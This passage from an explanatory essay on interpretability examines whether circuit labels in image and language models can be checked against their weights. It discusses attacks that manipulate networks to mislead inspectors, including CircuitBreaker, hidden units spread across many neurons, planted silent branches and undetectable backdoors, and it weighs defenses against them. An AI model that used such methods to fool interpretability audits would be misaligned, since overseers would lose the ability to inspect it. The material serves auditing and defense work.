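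The circuit's survival is also not very surprising, since ProxPulse was not designed to change it. A manipulator who expected an inspector to check upstream connections would try a different method.

### CircuitBreaker: changing the circuit

The second manipulation, CircuitBreaker, is designed to change the circuit itself, by lowering the rank of the kernels that originally ranked highest in the earlier layers while keeping the head's visualization and the network's predictions roughly the same. Nanfack and colleagues tested it on ten heads in each of conv3, conv4 and conv5, attacking each head separately.

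AlexNet's accuracy stayed close to its original 56.5%. The altered circuits reproduced their heads' activations about as well as the original circuits did, as long as they contained more than half of the kernels. But the new attribution ranks were only weakly correlated with the old ones, except in the head's own layer. Fine-tuning alone probably didn't cause this, because ProxPulse also fine-tuned the network and left the ranks mostly unchanged.

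If two units exchanged roles and visualizations, the ranks could change with little effect on what a researcher sees. Nanfack and colleagues therefore used CLIP to measure how similar the visualizations in the old and new circuits were. The visualizations mostly differed, so an exchange of roles does not seem to explain the change in ranks.

One of their examples is unit conv5:2, which seems to detect circular objects with a vertical axis. In its original circuit, units conv3:225 and conv3:322 appear to respond to circular outlines and conv3:112 to the axis. After they applied CircuitBreaker, the visualization of conv5:2 changed more than in their other examples but still had a circular outline, and the upstream visualizations showed circular patterns even more strongly. They judged that both the original and new circuits "seem plausible".

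### Both circuits may be correct

CircuitBreaker changed how the network computes the head's activation, and the new attribution scores may accurately reflect that change. The new circuit describes the altered network, while the old one describes the original, so the result doesn't show that a false circuit passed inspection.

Suppose units S and T both respond to arcs, and a circle detector receives 5 from S and 1 from T. After fine-tuning, it receives 1 from S and 5 from T. Its total input is still 6, but T now contributes more than S. The labels "arc" and "circle" are still correct and all the weights still have the right sign, so the consistency check should pass both the original circuit and the fine-tuned one.

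So CircuitBreaker is mainly evidence that circuits are not unique, as Méloux and colleagues found in small networks that nobody had manipulated. Beyond that, it shows that someone who controls the network can influence which circuit an inspector finds.

A company could still hide an embarrassing unit by spreading its work over many units, as with the switch in the fooling circuit. None of these units would rank high enough to appear in a diagram that shows four units per layer, so an inspector would miss what the company was hiding even if every label in the diagram were correct.

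To defeat the consistency check itself, a manipulator would have to give the head a false visualization and also make its neighbors' labels, and the signs and positions of their weights, fit it. Neither experiment did both. ProxPulse gave the head a false visualization but left much of the old circuit in place, while CircuitBreaker rearranged the circuit but left the head's visualization roughly as it was.

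The judgment that both circuits are plausible is also weak evidence. Nanfack and colleagues made it by eye, knowing which circuit was which, and they did not write down in advance what a plausible circuit for conv5:2 would contain. Circular outlines are common in visualizations, so it may be easy to find some in almost any circuit. A better test would be to mix real circuits with fake ones, made by placing one head's visualization above another head's upstream units, and ask people to pick out the fakes. If they could not, we would learn very little about a circuit from how plausible it looks.

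The diagrams leave out the signs of the weights too. A darker line means a higher attribution, which, as with kernels P and Q, is the same for excitation and inhibition. If units for circular outlines strongly inhibited the head in the new circuit, the diagram could look just as convincing. Someone comparing labels with signed weights would notice that the inhibition doesn't fit the labels. Nanfack and colleagues did not make this comparison, so their experiment does not show whether the consistency check would have found any inconsistency.

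### Attacking thirty circuits at once

Nanfack and colleagues also ran CircuitBreaker on 30 heads in conv4 at once. The circuits again preserved the heads' behavior when they kept a moderate or large share of their kernels, and accuracy fell by 0.7 points, to 55.8%. But the manipulation changed the circuits less. The rank correlation between old and new attribution scores was around 0.6 in the earlier layers, meaning about 80% of pairs of kernels kept their order. Of the two circuits they show from this experiment, one changed somewhat and the other barely did.

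This fits the idea that each additional circuit constrains the manipulator. An early unit usually belongs to many circuits, so a kernel that the manipulation pushes down for one head may be needed as a replacement in another head's circuit. The manipulation also has to preserve the network's accuracy. Someone trying to defeat the consistency check would face a similar problem, because each neighbor with an altered label has neighbors of its own, and the weights connecting them would have to fit the altered label too.

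However, one experiment with 30 heads does not show how quickly the difficulty grows with the number of heads. Nanfack and colleagues did not report results for 5 heads or 100, or for a manipulator willing to lose more accuracy. A company that wants to hide one fact about its model may need to attack only one circuit. The difficulty of attacking 30 protects an inspector only if hiding that fact requires consistent changes to many circuits.

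It is also unclear how strongly the attack affected single circuits. In a revised version of the paper, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2026) summarized CircuitBreaker's effect as a drop in attribution correlation from nearly perfect to about 0.6, and did not limit that figure to simultaneous attacks. If it also applies to heads attacked separately, their circuits were typically rearranged less than "weakly correlated" suggests.

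Most of Nanfack and colleagues' measurements come from AlexNet, which may not be representative either. They also used CircuitBreaker on a head in an early layer of ResNet-50, and the upstream units again changed a great deal. A larger network might give a manipulator more alternative routes. Bareeva and colleagues found that wider networks lost less accuracy under Gradient Slingshots, but nobody seems to have tested whether the same is true of manipulating circuits.

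### Guarantees against other changes

Nanfack and colleagues left defenses to future work. Some later methods provide guarantees about circuits, but against different kinds of change. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that a circuit can change when a researcher adds or removes a few example photographs. Its program repeatedly deletes a random selection of the photographs and finds the circuit again. It keeps the parts that appear in nearly every run, rejects those that almost never appear, and leaves the rest undecided.

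If the program deletes each photograph with probability p and requires agreement in more than a share τ of the runs, its decisions are guaranteed, at a chosen level of statistical confidence, to survive any r additions, deletions or replacements, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

For example, with p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. In a circuit for the class "African crocodile", the method kept a unit for teeth and left out a unit for birds, which was apparently in the circuit because of the particular photographs used.

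The guarantee assumes that the network stays the same. If someone had already altered the network with CircuitBreaker, the method could certify the rearranged circuit just as readily. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also offers a guarantee only for a fixed network. It describes a way to find circuits that provably keep working when the activations outside the circuit vary within a given range. Circuits found with the usual tests, which replace those activations with zeros or averages, often failed this stricter requirement.

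More stable circuits might still help an inspector indirectly, by making a deliberate rearrangement easier to see. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that the scores used to discover circuits vary a great deal from one input to another, even in networks nobody has manipulated. An inspector comparing a suspect network with an earlier copy could therefore mistake a rearrangement for ordinary variation.

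*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a certain restricted kind of network can plant behavior in it that no efficient method of inspecting the weights can find.

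## Neighbors that have several unrelated meanings

The consistency check works best when a short label covers everything a unit responds to. Unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1, which responds to both cats and cars, has no such label. Olah and colleagues report that feature visualizations of this unit show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no subtle property that they all share.

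Suppose 4e:55 has a weight of +0.7 to some later unit. The network multiplies the activation of 4e:55 by 0.7 whether a cat or a car produced it, so one weight represents several connections. A researcher can't tell from the weight which meaning made it useful in training. The problem is worse when both units are polysemantic. Olah and colleagues point out that two units with five meanings each have 25 connections between them, which can't be considered separately.

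In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say that the early circuits work was possible only because the weights it studied joined units that were not polysemantic. They add that the share of polysemantic units in InceptionV1 rises with depth. This is another reason the curve detectors were a favorable case.

### A mismatch that is not an error

The car detector in layer 4c, which responds to car windows above wheels, has a single clear meaning. This kind of arrangement can be easy to see. For one car unit, *Visualizing Weights* makes a feature visualization of the weighted combination of earlier units at each position its weights cover. The resulting grid of pictures shows windows above wheels.

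Olah and colleagues found that the network spreads the car feature over a number of units in the next layer that mostly detect other things, especially dogs, rather than forming another clean car detector. Suppose the weight from "car" to one of these "dog" units is +0.8. A car is no evidence of a dog, so the label "dog" implies a weight of zero or below, and the check flags the mismatch. The label is correct but incomplete, because the unit does detect dogs but also carries part of the information that a car is present.

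The other weights help distinguish an incomplete label from a wrong one. In the invented flower example, every weight contradicted the label. Here the weights from the snout, ear and fur units should still fit "dog", and only the weight from the car unit is unexpected.

The photographs that activate a neighbor most strongly may show only dogs, even if the neighbor also responds to other things. In some of the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, many units had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for others. Nearly all of such a unit's strongest activations would come from the main feature. An unexpected weight can therefore lead a researcher to suspect a meaning missing from the photographs, if the weight is large enough to be among those the researcher reads. *Visualizing Weights* cites polysemantic units as a reason to suspect that the many small weights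 matter.

### Why a network would mix cars with dogs

Olah and colleagues call this arrangement superposition. The network stores more features than a layer has units by spreading each feature over several units. The car detector interested them because the network first had a unit for cars alone and then mixed that feature with others, so the mixing was not a side effect of recognizing cars and dogs together. They suggest that the mixing frees units for more important tasks. A later layer can still recover the dog feature accurately as long as cars and dogs don't appear in the same photograph.

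A layer with n units has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions but vastly more that are almost perpendicular, so it can represent more features than it has units. If features use almost perpendicular directions, an active feature makes some others look slightly active too. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. If the interference is small, a negative bias followed by ReLU can remove it.

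"Toy Models of Superposition" demonstrates the tradeoff between storing more features and keeping them separate. It describes a network trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were often present, the network stored the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

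The pentagon shows why this way of storing features works better when they are rare. Suppose one feature has the value 1 and the others are 0. Reading off all five directions gives 1 for the active feature, 0.31 for its two neighbors on the pentagon and −0.81 for the other two. Adding a bias of −0.31 and then applying ReLU leaves 0.69 for the active feature and 0 for the rest.

Suppose two features at non-adjacent corners both have the value 1. Each gets 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which the bias and ReLU turn into zero. The corner between them gets 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, which they reduce to 0.31. The output therefore omits both features that are present and includes one that is absent. If each of the five features is independently present in 10% of inputs, two or more are present together in about 8% of inputs. If each is present in 1%, this falls to about 0.1%.

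Superposition is a hypothesis about why real networks have polysemantic units, and it may not explain all of them. A network could have enough units to give each feature its own and still store features along directions that don't line up with single units. Or a unit that seems to have two unrelated meanings could be responding to a single property that the researcher has no word for.

### Wrong labels that pass

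Polysemantic neighbors can also hide a labeling error. Suppose a later unit detects cats but a researcher has labeled it "car". Its weight from 4e:55 is +0.7 because 4e:55 responds to cats. But 4e:55 also responds to the fronts of cars, so the weight seems to support the wrong label.

Suppose that any two meanings have a 0.1 probability of fitting a given weight by chance, and that the pairs are independent. With 25 pairs, the probability that at least one fits is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 0.93.

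| Meanings of one unit | Meanings of the other | Pairs | Chance that at least one pair fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 0.93 |

A researcher who accepts any fitting pair as support can therefore find support for almost any label. Checking more neighbors doesn't help much, because with ten neighbors of this kind, all ten weights appear to fit by chance almost half the time.

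Committing to one meaning for the unit under study helps a great deal. Each neighbor with five meanings then gives only five pairs of meanings to compare, and the chance that all ten neighbors fit drops to about 1 in 7,500. The real chance is probably higher, since neighbors often share meanings and their fits are not independent. The value of 0.1 is also invented, and an imaginative researcher could see a fit in considerably more than a tenth of the pairs.

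The car circuit makes this harder, because the correct response to a mismatch there was to add "and cars" to the label "dog". Adding a meaning can also make a wrong label seem to fit the weights, so the added meaning needs its own test. If a dog unit also represents cars, photographs of cars without dogs should raise its pre-activation, and removing the car unit in 4c should lower it on those photographs.

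### Reading several weights together

A single weight from a polysemantic unit is ambiguous, but a set of weights may not be. Let unit u respond to cats and cars, and unit v only to cars. A later unit has a weight of +1 from u, a weight of −1 from v and a bias of zero. With invented activations, this gives:

| Photograph | u | v | Pre-activation of the later unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | 4 | 0 | 4 |
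| A car | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| A cat beside a car | 9 | 5 | 4 |

The later unit detects cats. Neither weight shows this alone, since the +1 could mean cats or cars and the −1 shows only that cars count against something. Together they give each meaning an effective weight:

W_m = Σ_i w_i s_im

where w_i is the weight from unit i and s_im is how strongly unit i responds to meaning m. For cats this is 1×1 + (−1)×0 = 1, and for cars it is 1×1 + (−1)×1 = 0.

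The calculation works only if the researcher includes v and knows that it also carries the car meaning. Without v, the later unit looks like a detector for cats and cars, and the correct label "cat" seems incomplete. The result also depends on the sizes of the activations and weights. If v reached an activation of only 2 on the photograph of the car, the weight of −1 would leave the later unit with a pre-activation of 3.

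A researcher can at least tell that a unit is missing from the calculation, because the pre-activation is a sum. If u contributes 5 on the photograph of the car and the pre-activation is zero, the bias and the other inputs must together contribute −5. The researcher can then search for units that are active on cars and have negative weights. This requires measured activations as well as weights.

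Elhage and colleagues found a similar cancellation in a small network trained to compute absolute values. In their example, a unit receives two inputs with weights 2 and −½ and connects to the two matching outputs with weights ½ and 2. If the first input is 1 and the second is 0, the unit's activation is 2. The first output correctly receives 1, but the second receives 4 when it should receive nothing. Another unit strongly inhibits the second output, and ReLU sets the result to zero. Someone who read only the first unit's weights would wrongly conclude that the first input drives the second output.

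Leaving out part of the calculation can be misleading in language models too. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) describes a learned feature that fires strongly only on line breaks. Position in the text explains almost nothing about when the feature fires, even though its largest positive direct weights come from positions. This is because position also reaches the feature through attention, the part of the model that moves information between words, and the two contributions add up to a roughly constant amount.

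### Listing the meanings and sorting the photographs

The simplest way to handle a neighbor with several meanings is to list them all in its label, such as "cat face, cat leg or car front". The longer label alone makes wrong labels more likely to pass, because it adds pairs of meanings to check against a single weight. The list becomes useful if the researcher can measure each meaning's effect separately, using only photographs where that meaning is active.

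In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) separate a unit's meanings by grouping the 100 photographs that activate it most. For each photograph, they calculate the contribution of every unit in the layer below by multiplying that lower unit's activation by the rate at which the original unit's activation changes with it. A clustering program then groups photographs with similar lists of contributions. For 4e:55, we'd expect whisker units to contribute on some photographs and headlight units on others. A researcher can treat each group as a "virtual" unit, and label and check it on its own.

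In ResNet networks, the method split one unit into "hairy dog" and "maze". Its groups were more distinct than those from an earlier method that clusters activations, but Dreyer and colleagues measured distinctness with CLIP rather than human judges. They also fixed the number of groups in advance, usually at two, so the method would split even a unit with a single meaning. And because the method chooses groups to have similar contributors, the fact that contributors within a group seem to belong together is weaker evidence that the method works.

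*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) takes the 50 image patches that excite a unit most and sorts them into groups, letting the data determine how many. It then calculates a separate connection from each important upstream unit to each group and keeps the connection's sign, which the consistency check needs. Two units can therefore have a positive connection for one meaning and a negative one for another, although the underlying weights are the same.

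In tests on ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet, an upstream unit's importance score predicted fairly well how much the set of top patches changed when that unit alone was removed, with a correlation above 0.6 in every layer tested. Removing more units at once weakened the correlation. The test treated all of a unit's patches together, so it supports the scores in general but not the separate connections for each meaning.

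NeurFlow also takes its patches from images that the network assigns to one class. If that class is a breed of cat, the patches for 4e:55 may contain no cars, and the researcher would list only the cat meanings. Both methods rely on the strongest activations, so they can miss a weaker second meaning. Adding moderate activations would take more work and make the groups noisier.

Even if the groups are right, the results of checking a unit on selected inputs apply only to similar inputs. Elhage and colleagues say that such local descriptions are unlikely to be enough for claims about safety, which have to hold for unusual inputs too. The silent units of Geirhos and colleagues are an example, because their planted branches contribute nothing on photographs, however a researcher sorts the photographs.

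### Replacing units with directions

The more ambitious remedy is to label directions, which are weighted combinations of units, instead of individual units. In the invented example, u − v is a direction that responds only to cats. Olah and colleagues' definition of a circuit already allows this. The weight between two directions is the sum of the weights between their units, each multiplied by the two units' coefficients in those directions. If every direction had one meaning, a researcher could compare labels with weights as before.

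Researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders to find the right directions, which is the difficult part. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* applies one to unit 3b:359, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split the unit mainly into two features that each responded to one orientation and a third that still responded to both. When Liv Gorton, who wrote the paper, trained two more autoencoders with stronger pressure to use few features at a time, the third feature shrank and the other two grew. This suggests that the mixed feature was a flaw in the method and not something the network uses. But it also means that the features available to label depend on a setting the researcher chose.

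Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, also trained sparse autoencoders on layers 4a to 4e, which include the layers of the car circuit. In one small circuit he found, features for animals facing left and right in 4b feed an animal feature in 4c, which feeds features for fluffy white fur and dogs' legs in 4d. The labels form a sensible sequence, but the paper gives only examples, not a systematic test. It also describes the feature in 4c in two ways, as detecting animals' faces and as detecting animals near the bottom of the image. These descriptions imply different weights, so checking them against the actual weights could help to choose between them. The paper does not examine the car feature or 4e:55.

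*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports that weights between features, which are directions, are generally easier to interpret than weights between units. But some weights between features are interference weights, which are not meaningful.

Using directions instead of units has drawbacks. A researcher has to train an extra network for each layer without knowing how many features to look for. Bozoukov notes that up to 90% of the features in a large ordinary autoencoder may never activate. Elhage and colleagues add that the features do not correspond to identifiable parts of the network. Because ReLU acts on single units, labels for directions do not fully describe the actual computation.

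*Visualizing Weights* reports a similar problem with a simpler method that summarizes a unit's incoming weights as a few components. The components can also be polysemantic, and each unit gets a different set of them, which makes it hard to understand the whole network.

Using directions also multiplies the number of connections. The tiny language model had 2.9 million parameters but about 331 million connections between its features, words, positions and outputs, far too many for a person to compare with labels one at a time.

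## Automated checks on learned features and sparse networks

With so many connections, a program has to do at least part of the checking. It needs features whose connections it can calculate, and a way to tell which of those connections are meaningful.

### Weights between transcoder features

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result to them. Within each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Many of the MLP's units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

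A sparse autoencoder splits the activations at one place in a network into a few active features and reconstructs the same activations from them. It shows which features are present but not how the MLP computes one set of features from the previous one.

A transcoder is a sparse substitute for the MLP itself. It receives the MLP's input and learns to produce the MLP's output, with only a few features active at a time. Each feature i has a reading vector e_i, which determines what activates it, and a writing vector d_i, which it adds to the output. For an input vector x, the feature's activation is

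f_i = max(0, e_i · x + b_i)

where the dot product e_i · x multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and b_i is a bias. The transcoder's output is the sum of f_i d_i over all features, plus a constant.

Since every layer adds its output to the token's vector, f_i d_i is still part of that vector when a later layer uses it. A later feature j takes the dot product of the vector with e_j, so feature i contributes

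f_i × (d_i · e_j)

to the pre-activation of feature j. The number d_i · e_j is therefore the direct weight from i to j. If d_i is (0.6, 0, 0.8) and e_j is (0, 0.6, 0.8), the weight is 0.64, and an activation of 5 contributes 3.2. As with single units, a program can compare the sign of this weight with the two features' labels.

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) was among the first papers to use transcoders. It combined them with sparse autoencoders to compute each feature's effect without approximating the MLP's behavior. But the formula covers only the direct path from feature i to feature j. Feature i can also affect feature j through attention, and many models rescale the vector between layers. The transcoder also reproduces the MLP imperfectly, so a mismatch between labels and weights could come from the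 transcoder even if the labels describe the model correctly.

### Large weights between unrelated features

In Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, each token's vector has 2,304 numbers, and a widely used set of transcoders has 16,384 features per layer. That many feature vectors cannot all be perpendicular, so some unrelated features must have nonzero weights between them.

In an idealized case where every reading and writing vector has length 1 and points in a random direction, the dot product of two such vectors is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√2304 = 1/48, or about 0.021. About 0.27% of normally distributed values lie more than three standard deviations from the average, so about 44 of the 16,384 features in one earlier layer would have a weight beyond ±0.0625 to any given later feature by chance. A feature with 21 layers before it would have about 930 such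 weights.

A program that compared labels with these raw weights would flag many mismatches even when a feature was labeled correctly. It would also count some weights that arose by chance as support, whenever the labels of the two connected features happened to be related.

Raising the cutoff to five standard deviations, or 0.104, would remove nearly all the chance weights. It would also remove a real connection with a weight of 0.05, and about 270 chance weights from the same layer would be larger than that in magnitude. Vectors in a trained network are not random, so the real numbers could be quite different.

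In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) at Anthropic studied the problem in networks small enough that the right answer was known. One network had to pass 100 features through only 20 numbers and return each feature unchanged. Ideally, each feature would have a positive weight to itself and zero weights to the other 99. The trained network also had many nonzero weights between different features, which are called interference weights. When they trained a second network from a different random start, the weights from each feature to itself were clearly positive in both networks, but the value of an interference weight in one network did not predict its value in the other.

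A program can't reliably pick out the real weights by ignoring small ones, because the two kinds of weight can overlap in size. Olah and colleagues had seen this overlap in an earlier language model, and they built a more complicated toy network that reproduced it. They had to search for settings that produced the overlap, so the toy network shows that it is possible but not how common it is. They ask readers to treat all their results with low confidence.

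The tiny language model with 331 million connections provides better evidence. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports that the largest direct weight from the token "IN" to a possible next token goes to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight can only make the model's predictions worse. Neither label can be wrong, because the tokenizer fixes what each token stands for. A program that treated every large, strange weight as evidence of a bad label would therefore be wrong in this case.

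A feature's largest weights sometimes indicate what it detects. The largest weights from a feature for Chinese text go to tokens that begin Chinese characters or end Chinese sentences. But a feature that responds to the endings of words in French and other European languages has its largest weights to tokens in Arabic script, so a researcher who knew only those weights might label it "Arabic".

A weight's effect on the model separates the two kinds better than its size does. Researchers can estimate how much removing a weight would change the model's predictions, which the article calls the weight's effectiveness. When the researchers sorted the weights from "IN" this way, "utions" dropped far down the list and sensible capitalized continuations rose to the top. Removing the least effective 70% of all weights raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only about 0.01, compared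 with a total loss of about 3.3 at the end of training. But close to half of the weights they sampled helped the model on average, though often only slightly, so even a perfect filter would leave tens of millions of weights to interpret in a model with a single layer.

### Filtering by joint activity

In larger models, one can filter connections with less computation by checking whether the two features are active together. Anthropic researchers had earlier used a measure called target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), which increases the weight between features that are often active together and reduces it between features that rarely are. If an "insect" feature and a "frequently asked questions" feature are never active together, their adjusted weight is zero, even if the raw weight is large.

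In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) object that the adjusted weights often differ greatly from the raw ones and depend on the texts used to measure activity. The adjustment can also hide inhibition. If one feature always silences another, the two are never active together, so a strong negative weight between them disappears from the results.

This kind of filter would help against the silent units of Geirhos and colleagues. Their planted branches are never active on photographs, so the filter would set the incoming weights that seemed to support the false label to zero. But it would also hide connections that matter only on rare inputs, which may be the ones an inspector cares about most. Olah and colleagues think interference weights can probably be ignored when checking what a model is trying to do, but say this needs serious scrutiny. They also mention a hypothesis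 that interference weights help cause adversarial examples.

### Deriving labels from the weights

WeightLens, one of two methods that Golimblevskaia and colleagues propose, reasons in the opposite direction from the consistency check. It uses the weights and the labels of earlier features to produce a label for a new one. The program starts with the earliest layer and does the following for each feature:

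1. It multiplies the feature's reading vector by the vector of every token in the vocabulary and keeps the tokens with unusually large results as candidates.
2. It calculates the direct weights from features in each earlier layer, keeps those more than three standard deviations from the average, and adds the tokens in those features' labels to the candidates.
3. It runs each candidate token through the model alone and keeps only the tokens that activate the feature.

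The label is the list of surviving tokens, with different forms of the same word merged. The program needs neither a collection of texts nor a second language model to write it.

The second step lets WeightLens label features that the token weights alone would not explain. In Gemma-2-2B, a feature in layer 20 responds to forms of the word "all", but its largest direct token weights are from "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. It also has a very strong weight from a feature in layer 18, whose largest token weights are from "All", "all" and "ALL". WeightLens can give the later feature the same label. When Golimblevskaia and colleagues ran the model on a sentence beginning "The team completed all", the connection between the two features was one of the strongest influences on the later one.

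The third step is needed because, in the idealized calculation, a cutoff of three standard deviations lets through about 44 weights per layer by chance. Feature L21F199, in layer 21, mainly responds to mentions of insects that live on plants, especially their larvae. One of its strongest incoming weights comes from a feature for questions and FAQ pages. A consistency check on the raw weights would treat this as evidence against the insect label, even though the feature's behavior supports that label. WeightLens removes the unrelated tokens because they do not activate L21F199.

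Skipping this step would do more damage in later layers, because each label is used as evidence for the labels after it. Golimblevskaia and colleagues warn that noise from unvalidated connections "would compound and rapidly degrade" the descriptions. If each label had a 90% chance of being right when the label before it was right, a label inherited through 10 steps would be right about 35% of the time, and one through 20 steps about 12%.

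The consistency check could not catch these errors, because a label inherited from a neighbor automatically fits that neighbor. If an early feature were wrongly labeled "FAQ" and five later features inherited that label, the weights among all six would look consistent. Running the tokens through the model tests each label without relying on its neighbors' labels, as testing labels on new photographs does for image networks.

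Testing each token by itself also discards real connections. Feature L3F9607 responds to Python code that draws plots and has a strong weight from a feature for "plots" and "plotted". Neither word activates it without the surrounding code, so WeightLens drops both. WeightLens keeps "receptor", which activates the feature by itself and often appears in the texts that activate it most strongly. The existing description on Neuronpedia, a website that collects descriptions of features, mentions only plotting code and so leaves out "receptor".

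Golimblevskaia and colleagues tested WeightLens on GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. For Gemma, they compared WeightLens's labels with Neuronpedia's and with those from MaxAct*, a method in which a language model reads texts that strongly activate a feature and describes what they have in common. The table gives averages over the ten layers they report, with about 250 features per layer.

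| Score | WeightLens | Neuronpedia | MaxAct* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity: new texts written from the label activate the feature | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Responsiveness: existing texts that fit the label activate it more than others | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Purity: the feature activates only on texts that fit the label | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Faithfulness: changing the feature changes the model's output as the label predicts | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

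WeightLens scores higher on clarity partly because it keeps only tokens that activate the feature, and texts written from its labels tend to contain those tokens. Its lower purity suggests that its labels more often miss other things a feature responds to. Faithfulness is close to zero for all three methods, probably because changing one feature rarely affects the output much.

WeightLens also finds no label for many features. It produced validated descriptions for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. It does especially poorly in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, where many features respond to a word only in certain contexts. Labels based on activating texts are also poor for the features that WeightLens cannot describe.

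For those features, Golimblevskaia and colleagues propose a companion method, CircuitLens, which identifies the earlier words that caused a feature to activate and the later words it helped produce. One feature in layer 21 activates on the word "on" and on certain verbs, but mainly helps the model write phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". A label that described only what activates this feature would leave out its effect on the output. CircuitLens needs a collection of texts, and a language model to write the descriptions.

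These tests compare the quality of descriptions. Testing the consistency check would require planting false labels and counting how many the program catches, which these tests do not do.

### Automatic circuits in image networks

Programs for image networks also consider both how units are connected and how similar their meanings are. *Granular Concept Circuits*, by Kwon, Lee and Choi, describes a program that takes a photograph, sets one unit's activation to zero, and measures how far the activation of each unit in the next layer falls. It then compares the images that most strongly activate the earlier unit with those that most strongly activate each later unit. If 4 of the earlier unit's top 10 images are also among a later unit's top 10, their overlap is 0.4. The program connects two units only if both the effect and the overlap are high enough, then repeats the process from each newly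 connected unit to build a circuit through the network. For a photograph of a scoreboard, it found 17 circuits, including ones that seem to concern the sky, flags and a clock.

Kwon and colleagues added the overlap requirement to exclude strong links between units with unrelated meanings, which they consider spurious. But those links can be the most informative ones for someone checking labels. For example, the requirement would probably remove the connection from InceptionV1's car detector to its dog units, making the dog circuit look cleaner than it is. The program also counts any inhibition as zero, so it would leave out the inhibition between left-facing and right-facing dogs. An inspector could instead use the same two scores to find pairs of units with a large effect and little overlap, and examine those first.

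NeurFlow, which Cao and colleagues designed to separate the meanings of polysemantic units, selects connections by their effect alone. It looks for the small set of earlier units whose removal would most change which image patches excite a later unit. Testing every set would take too long, so the program estimates each earlier unit's importance by gradually raising its activation from zero to its actual value and averaging how strongly the later unit responds along the way. Unlike expanded weights, this estimate takes ReLU into account. The program then groups units in the same layer that respond to similar patches and calculates the connections between groups. Grouping makes a label depend less on any single unit, but it can also hide a unit that does not belong.

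Neither Kwon and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues appears to have tested their program on deliberately wrong labels. Both programs are designed to find circuits, and NeurFlow does not start from labels, so a good-looking result is not evidence that either would expose a false label.

### Training networks with few connections

Another approach is to train a network with few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A network with so few connections can't easily spread a computation across many units, which should discourage superposition.

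They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task well with every other part frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss.

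The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One of its channels is positive on both kinds of opening quotation mark, and another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. An attention head uses the first channel to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. Because the second channel can be negative, a positive weight from it does not always excite the unit that receives it, and the channel's label has to specify which sign stands for which mark.

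The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 that the task uses. A researcher could compare all of them with the labels, but doing the same for the thousands of expanded weights into a curve detector is impractical. The many weights that are exactly zero also can't add up to a larger influence, as many small weights could.

Gao and colleagues also tested the circuits by removal. Freezing every part of the network outside a circuit at its average preserved performance on the circuit's task, and removing only the circuit severely harmed performance. They caution that this kind of freezing is an imperfect test.

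Another of their circuits shows how examining the weights can correct a label that is nearly right. The circuit decides whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two, using a channel that seems to represent how deeply the list is nested. But an attention head calculates the channel's value by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so the value should shrink as the list gets longer. They predicted that the model would close a long nested list with too few brackets. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. A researcher who labeled the channel "nesting depth" from short examples would have been misled.

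These are favorable cases because Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple. Interpreting each one by hand took about a day. The parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the explanation have another 1,217. Some nodes in the sparse models are still polysemantic.

A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense one of comparable ability. For a fixed total size, making the weights sparser makes the model less capable. Larger models improve this tradeoff, but Gao and colleagues have not been able to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect the method to produce models that compete with the most capable ones. As a possible way around this, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with extra layers that translate between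 their activations. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. They describe these results as preliminary.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* cites a replication by Drori, which found that small circuits in sparse models can be easy to interpret and still misrepresent how the model computes its answer. The paper also mentions a newer kind of transcoder that targets interference directly by removing most connections between features during training.

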